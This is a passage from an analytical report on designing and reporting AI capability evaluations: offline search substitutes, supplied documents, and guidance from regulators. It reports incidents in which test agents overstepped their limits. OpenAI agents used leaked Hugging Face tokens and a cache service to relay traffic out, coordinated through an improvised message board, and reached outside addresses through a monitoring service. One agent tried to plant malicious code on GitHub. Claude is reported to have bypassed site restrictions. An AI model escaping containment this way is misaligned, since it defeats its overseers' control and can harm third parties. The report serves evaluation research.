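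The agents spent much of their effort on tasks that they may have had no proper way to solve. No model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. OpenAI blames the combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

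Missing documents had caused similar behaviour two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent given a spreadsheet task could not open the online files it linked to, and tried to reach them through the package service. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that the environment lacked, and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Withholding information therefore carries its own risk, because a persistent agent may go looking for whatever the task requires. In both cases, supplying the files would have removed the immediate reason to search.

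OpenAI also concluded that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without source code. A failed ExploitGym task would suggest much less ability. But many agents shared what they learned over several days, and some used more computing power than OpenAI's public products allow. The incident therefore isn't good evidence of what one agent could do in an ordinary test, starting with no earlier findings.

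### Restrictions after July

OpenAI now limits outgoing connections from its research systems to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk work is not allowed direct or indirect internet access, but it can use a service that supplies cached web content when a specific task needs it. Other research can use this service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves, case by case.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an "offline world" for its most advanced models. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) explains that OpenAI saves and indexes real web pages so that models can practise searching and browsing without contacting the sites. OpenAI now does all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its frontier models this way.

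The new environment also had holes, which OpenAI found by having its own agents attack it, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). In one test, Huxiu reported, an agent reached outside addresses through a monitoring service that the environment still needed. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems. Its November policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, still relies on isolated environments to contain models during research.

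Anthropic has gone further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), which also reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut covers all evaluations and will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic will therefore need a substitute for the live web in any new evaluation that depends on search.

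### Three substitutes for live search

Testers can replace an open connection in three main ways, each of which preserves a different part of an attacker's situation.

| Substitute | Realism it keeps | Realism it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies of web pages | The model must write queries and choose among many pages | New pages, pages that nobody saved, and sites that respond to the user |
| List of approved sites | Current pages and working downloads from those sites | Sources that the tester did not think of |
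| Document folder inside an isolated test | The position of an attacker who already has the files | The search for anything outside the folder |

Stored copies of web pages work better for general information than for information on a specific target. OpenAI warns that coverage and freshness vary by site, language and region in ChatGPT's offline search, which also retrieves only saved pages. A collection may well include a well-known biology paper, but it probably won't include a small company's staff page or a flaw report published yesterday. A tester who knows the target can add its website to the collection. Stored copies also allow more precise blocking, because the tester can search the collection for answers in advance and remove only the pages that contain them.

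A cache protects outsiders only if it cannot forward requests to live sites. In May, OpenAI's agents had access to a service called WebCache that could forward them. Using login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed, the agents went through WebCache to create a repository on Hugging Face and then a relay to reach other addresses. A collection of saved pages with no outside connection could not have forwarded those requests.

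An approved list of sites would let agents download tools, which was one of AISI's original reasons for allowing internet access. But many useful sites also let visitors post. AISI's agent tried to plant malicious code on GitHub, an obvious site to approve for a cyber test. Letting agents read and download but not log in or upload would prevent much of this. The tester would also have to exclude sites that fetch other pages on request, since OpenAI's agents used a public screenshot service to get information from elsewhere.

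Giving the model a folder of documents best simulates an attacker who is an insider or has stolen the files. A folder is also the easiest substitute for internet access to repeat exactly and to give to human participants. But a folder with only the three relevant papers shows the model which papers matter, which a novice attacker might not know. If testers add many irrelevant files, the model has to pick out the relevant ones, but it still doesn't have to search for them elsewhere. A folder can also contain the answer by accident. For example, if testers supply a program's source code with its full version history, that history may include the fix, which reveals the flaw.

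How much realism a test loses by going offline depends on the task. The loss is probably small for self-contained hacking puzzles, where gpt-oss rarely found anything useful by browsing, and larger for biology questions with answers in the literature. Reconnaissance on people is the hardest task to test offline, because much of the information is recent, scattered and about real individuals. A tester could invent a company, its staff and the web pages an attacker might find about them, then put everything inside the isolated test. This would take a lot of work, and the invented pages would probably be tidier than real ones, but no real person would receive the agent's messages.

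## How should a tester choose and report the information supplied?

If a model fails a cyber test in which it received no documents, its developer may conclude that an attacker with documents would fail too. That conclusion assumes that extra information never makes the model do worse, that the tester supplied everything the attacker could get, and that the model made good use of it.

Let *A* be the attacker's information, *T* the information the tester supplied, and *B* the best success rate that anyone could get from the model with a given set of information. The argument is then

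attacker's success rate ≤ *B*(*A*) ≤ *B*(*T*) ≈ measured score

The first step is true by definition. The second requires that *T* contains everything in *A* and that extra information never hurts. The last requires that the model did about as well as it could with *T*. If all three hold, a low score implies a low limit on what the attacker can achieve.

In a closed-book test, *T* is empty, so the second step fails for almost any real attacker. A low score then applies to that attacker only if the missing documents would not have helped, perhaps because the model had learned their contents in training or because it failed at a step that no document covers. We know that most of GPT-4.1's failures on CyberGym without the patch were not due to missing that information, but only because somebody also ran the test with the patch, and GPT-4.1 still failed 83% of the tasks.

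### A counterexample to each assumption

An exercise by government institutes produced counterexamples to all three assumptions, mostly by accident. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), institutes from Britain, Australia and the European Union tested two openly released models, labelled E and F, as agents on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks), with ten attempts at each task.

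Extra information can hurt if it is wrong. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Accurate information can mislead too, as when AutoGPT did better without descriptions of the flaws. In the joint exercise, adding a worked example and an instruction to reason step by step lowered Model F's Intercode score from 56.5% to 50.8% and Model E's from 67.5% to 62.8%. However, the exercise's statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts.

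An attacker can get around this problem by running the model with and without a document and keeping whichever result works. That is easy in hacking, but in biology a misleading protocol could waste weeks. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should also run it both ways.

The second assumption did not hold for another Intercode task, which required a file from the internet. Each model failed all ten of its attempts, apparently because the test environment could not reach the website. The researchers opened the same file in an ordinary browser, so we can learn almost nothing from the 20 failures about an attacker who has one.

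This may have been a wider problem. An automated scan of the logs found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 Intercode tasks that the models usually failed, but in very few of the easier ones. Missing files may have made some of the 40 tasks hard. But agents also try more things on hard tasks, so they are more likely to run into a blocked connection.

As for the third assumption, both models often made poor use of what they had. Model F explicitly gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, and Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55.3% of its runs. An attacker could tell the model to carry on or start again. Starting again can work, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others.

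A document may also fail to reach the model in full. The software around the agents cut off long output in 7.4% of Model E's uses of the Python tool. A tester who puts a long manual in a folder should therefore check the logs for whether the model opened it and reached the relevant page.

### Which settings changed the agents' results

The joint exercise deliberately varied temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), the number of attempts, the token limit, the prompt and the tools, but not the documents.

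Temperature was the only setting in the statistical analysis that had a significant effect, and only on Model E. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, that model's average Intercode score fell by about 39%. (The summary at the end of the report swaps the two models.) Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes.

Removing a tool had no significant effect on success, because the agents found other ways to do the same work, such as running Python through the command line. But without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode and Model F 120 times as many. Missing information could also make an agent use many more tokens before it succeeds, and a tester who compares only success rates would not notice.

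These results do not show that testers can ignore prompts, tools and budgets. The exercise covered two models, with only two variations each of the prompts and tools, and Cybench was so hard for both models that its results showed little. More capable agents can make better use of a larger budget, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on *CyberGym-E2E*.

Seah and colleagues also recommend checking that agents have the resources they need for every task. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. These figures are rough because a search for "timeout" can also match harmless delays. The researchers also thought that better models could have solved most of the affected tasks anyway. Even so, the results suggest that testers who carefully control the token limit and temperature can still withhold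 a necessary file by mistake.

### Giving the model more than the attacker has

A tester can make the opposite error by supplying information the attacker could not obtain, such as a private report or the location of an unknown flaw, and then treating the score as what the attacker could achieve. The table shows what each result suggests, assuming that extra information does not make the model perform worse and that the model uses it well.

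| Information the model had | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the attacker has | Shows little about the attacker | The attacker could probably succeed |
| More than the attacker has | The attacker would probably fail | Shows little about the attacker |

A test can therefore provide better evidence when the model fails than when it succeeds. If an agent with the consultant's report cannot break into the small company, a stranger using the same agent without the report probably can't either.

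Access to a document also changes over time. Before a project's maintainers publish a patch, hardly anyone outside the project has it, so a CyberGym score from a model given the patch overstates what an attacker looking for an unknown flaw could do. Once the patch is public, the same score applies to an attacker targeting machines whose owners have not installed it.

Testers should also explain why they think an attacker could not get a document. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect bug-bounty reports, which a tester might have assumed only the companies and the original reporters had.

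### Generous or realistic documents?

One reason to supply generous information is the harm that could result from wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Testers usually have a few weeks, but attackers may have months after release to find or steal the documents that the testers left out. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the predecessor of CAISI, advises developers to err on the side of caution when the results of chemical and biological tests conflict.

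The same guidance recommends giving red teams, which try to get past a model's safeguards, at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. If the team still has less time or expertise than the attacker, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier. This advice concerns information about the model, but the same reasoning applies to information about a target. For example, a tester who can't spend two weeks scanning a company's network can give the agent a finished scan.

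A tester who supplies generous information can also cover many attackers with one test. If the model fails when given every document that any of them could plausibly hold, the tester doesn't have to work out which attackers hold which documents.

Supporters of realistic information want the score to reflect something that could happen. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, recommends that tests reflect the conditions of actual use as far as practical. The American draft partly supports this view, because it defines the risk as what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. If the folder contains the exact flaw and a working exploit, a high score may mostly reflect the folder's contents. A false alarm can also do harm, because the developer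 may hold back a model that defenders could have used to find and repair flaws.

Testers can use the two approaches in sequence, starting with a generous folder and stopping if the model fails despite having read and used the documents. If it succeeds, they can remove documents until the folder matches what a particular attacker would have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a similar order to save money, with cheap tests first, followed by more precise ones if the results are unclear or suggest a risk.

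This sequence has limits. Assembling extensive information for a biology test may itself be too dangerous. In hacking, the first stage will rarely be conclusive for the strongest models of late 2026, which can already succeed without supplied information, so testers would have to compare time and cost instead.

### What rules and guidance require

The European Commission's code of practice requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of relevant misusers, although its examples of elicitation do not include supplying documents. Signatories must also match the model's expected use, including access to equivalent tools. A company that plans to sell a model with web search would therefore need to test it with search or a close substitute.

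The code also gives testing teams a right to certain information, including relevant training data where appropriate. This could help testers check whether the model had already seen a document in training. If it had, a small gap between the closed-book and open-book scores would show only that supplying the document again made little difference to this model, not that the document was useless.

The code's examples may influence practice outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter might shape global expectations. A framework text from METR (2025), which draws partly on the code, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins. Supplying the model with generous information could serve as one such margin.

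The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used the code's wording to compare what eight developers report. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This kind of comparison is more likely to pick up differences in computing power and tools than differences in the documents supplied.

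The American draft deals with documents more directly. For chemical and biological tests, it suggests that developers consider giving the model a retrieval system for reference materials and disclose which tools the model had. It also recommends giving human experts access to all relevant web resources. For uplift trials, it describes one design in which participants receive a goal but no protocol, and another in which they receive a protocol with deliberate errors to find. The first roughly corresponds to an attacker without a protocol and the second to an attacker with one, but the draft does not propose comparing the two on the same task.

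For cyber tests, the draft suggests varying how much the model is told about the flaw, as a way to create more levels of difficulty. A tester could therefore follow the advice without considering which attackers would know each fact. The guidance is also voluntary, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording the model version, the provider, the code version and settings such as prompt templates. It doesn't list supplied documents separately, but it asks testers to keep full logs, which would show any text the model received. It also recommends turning off internet access unless it is essential, to prevent cheating. Its guidance does not cover agent tests or uplift trials in depth, although supplied documents probably matter most in those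 tests.

Developers' own policies also leave room for interpretation. OpenAI's condition that a model have "the right tools and access" does not specify which documents that includes. Meta's 2026 report included matching runs without retrieval, while Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview did not. A developer could probably follow most of this guidance and still publish a score without saying who could have had the documents the model was given.

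### An example report on one task

A useful report would identify who could have each document. In an example with invented results, the task is to copy one file from the small company's server. The tester first lists the documents.

| Document | Source | Cost to the attacker | Likely holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages, including the catalogue of known flaws | Saved copies in an offline search collection | Free | Anyone |
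| Software versions on every machine exposed to the internet | The tester's own scan | About two weeks of work | A criminal or state group |
| Network diagram and last year's consultant's report | The company's shared drive | Free for some employees; a break-in or bribe for anyone else | An insider, or someone who has stolen the files |

The tester then runs the same task under three conditions, each adding information to the one before. The model, tools, instructions and budget stay the same. Different professionals attempt the task in each condition, using the same documents as the model.

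| Information condition | Model's successes in 20 runs | Professionals who succeeded, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger: public web pages | 2 (10%) | 3 (30%) |
| Outside group: also the software versions | 5 (25%) | 5 (50%) |
| Insider: also the diagram and report | 15 (75%) | 8 (80%) |

Given the same information, the professionals succeeded three times as often as the model in the first condition and twice as often in the second. Their five-point lead in the third means very little with only ten people in the group. Comparing the model's 75% with the professionals' 30% would wrongly suggest that the model is more than twice as good, because only the model had the consultant's report in that comparison.

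The model's 10% success rate in the first row should not reassure the company much either. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 32%. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, a stranger who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real chance could be lower, because the company might notice early attempts or the same obstacle might stop most of them.

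The tester should also describe how the model used the documents. Suppose the logs show that in three of its five failures as an insider, the agent never opened the consultant's report. Those runs don't show that the report was unhelpful. The tester could publish their results alongside those of repeat runs in which the agent is told to read everything in the folder. To find out whether the diagram or the report made the difference, the tester would need a fourth condition with only one of them.

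The human comparison would cost more than the model runs. The tester can reset the model between runs, but a person who has read the consultant's report can't forget it, so each condition needs different people. Three conditions with ten people each require 30 professionals, who would cost $30,000 if each worked ten hours at $100 an hour. The model's 60 runs would cost about $10,000 at $168 each, the cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range. A tester who can't afford 30 professionals could test people in one condition and compare their results only with the model's score in that condition.

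The public report can leave out the documents. For chemical and biological risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests publishing general categories of attacker and the factors used to assess them, and considering whether to limit detailed scenarios to a smaller group. A tester could similarly publish the two tables and share the folder only with people who need to check the result.
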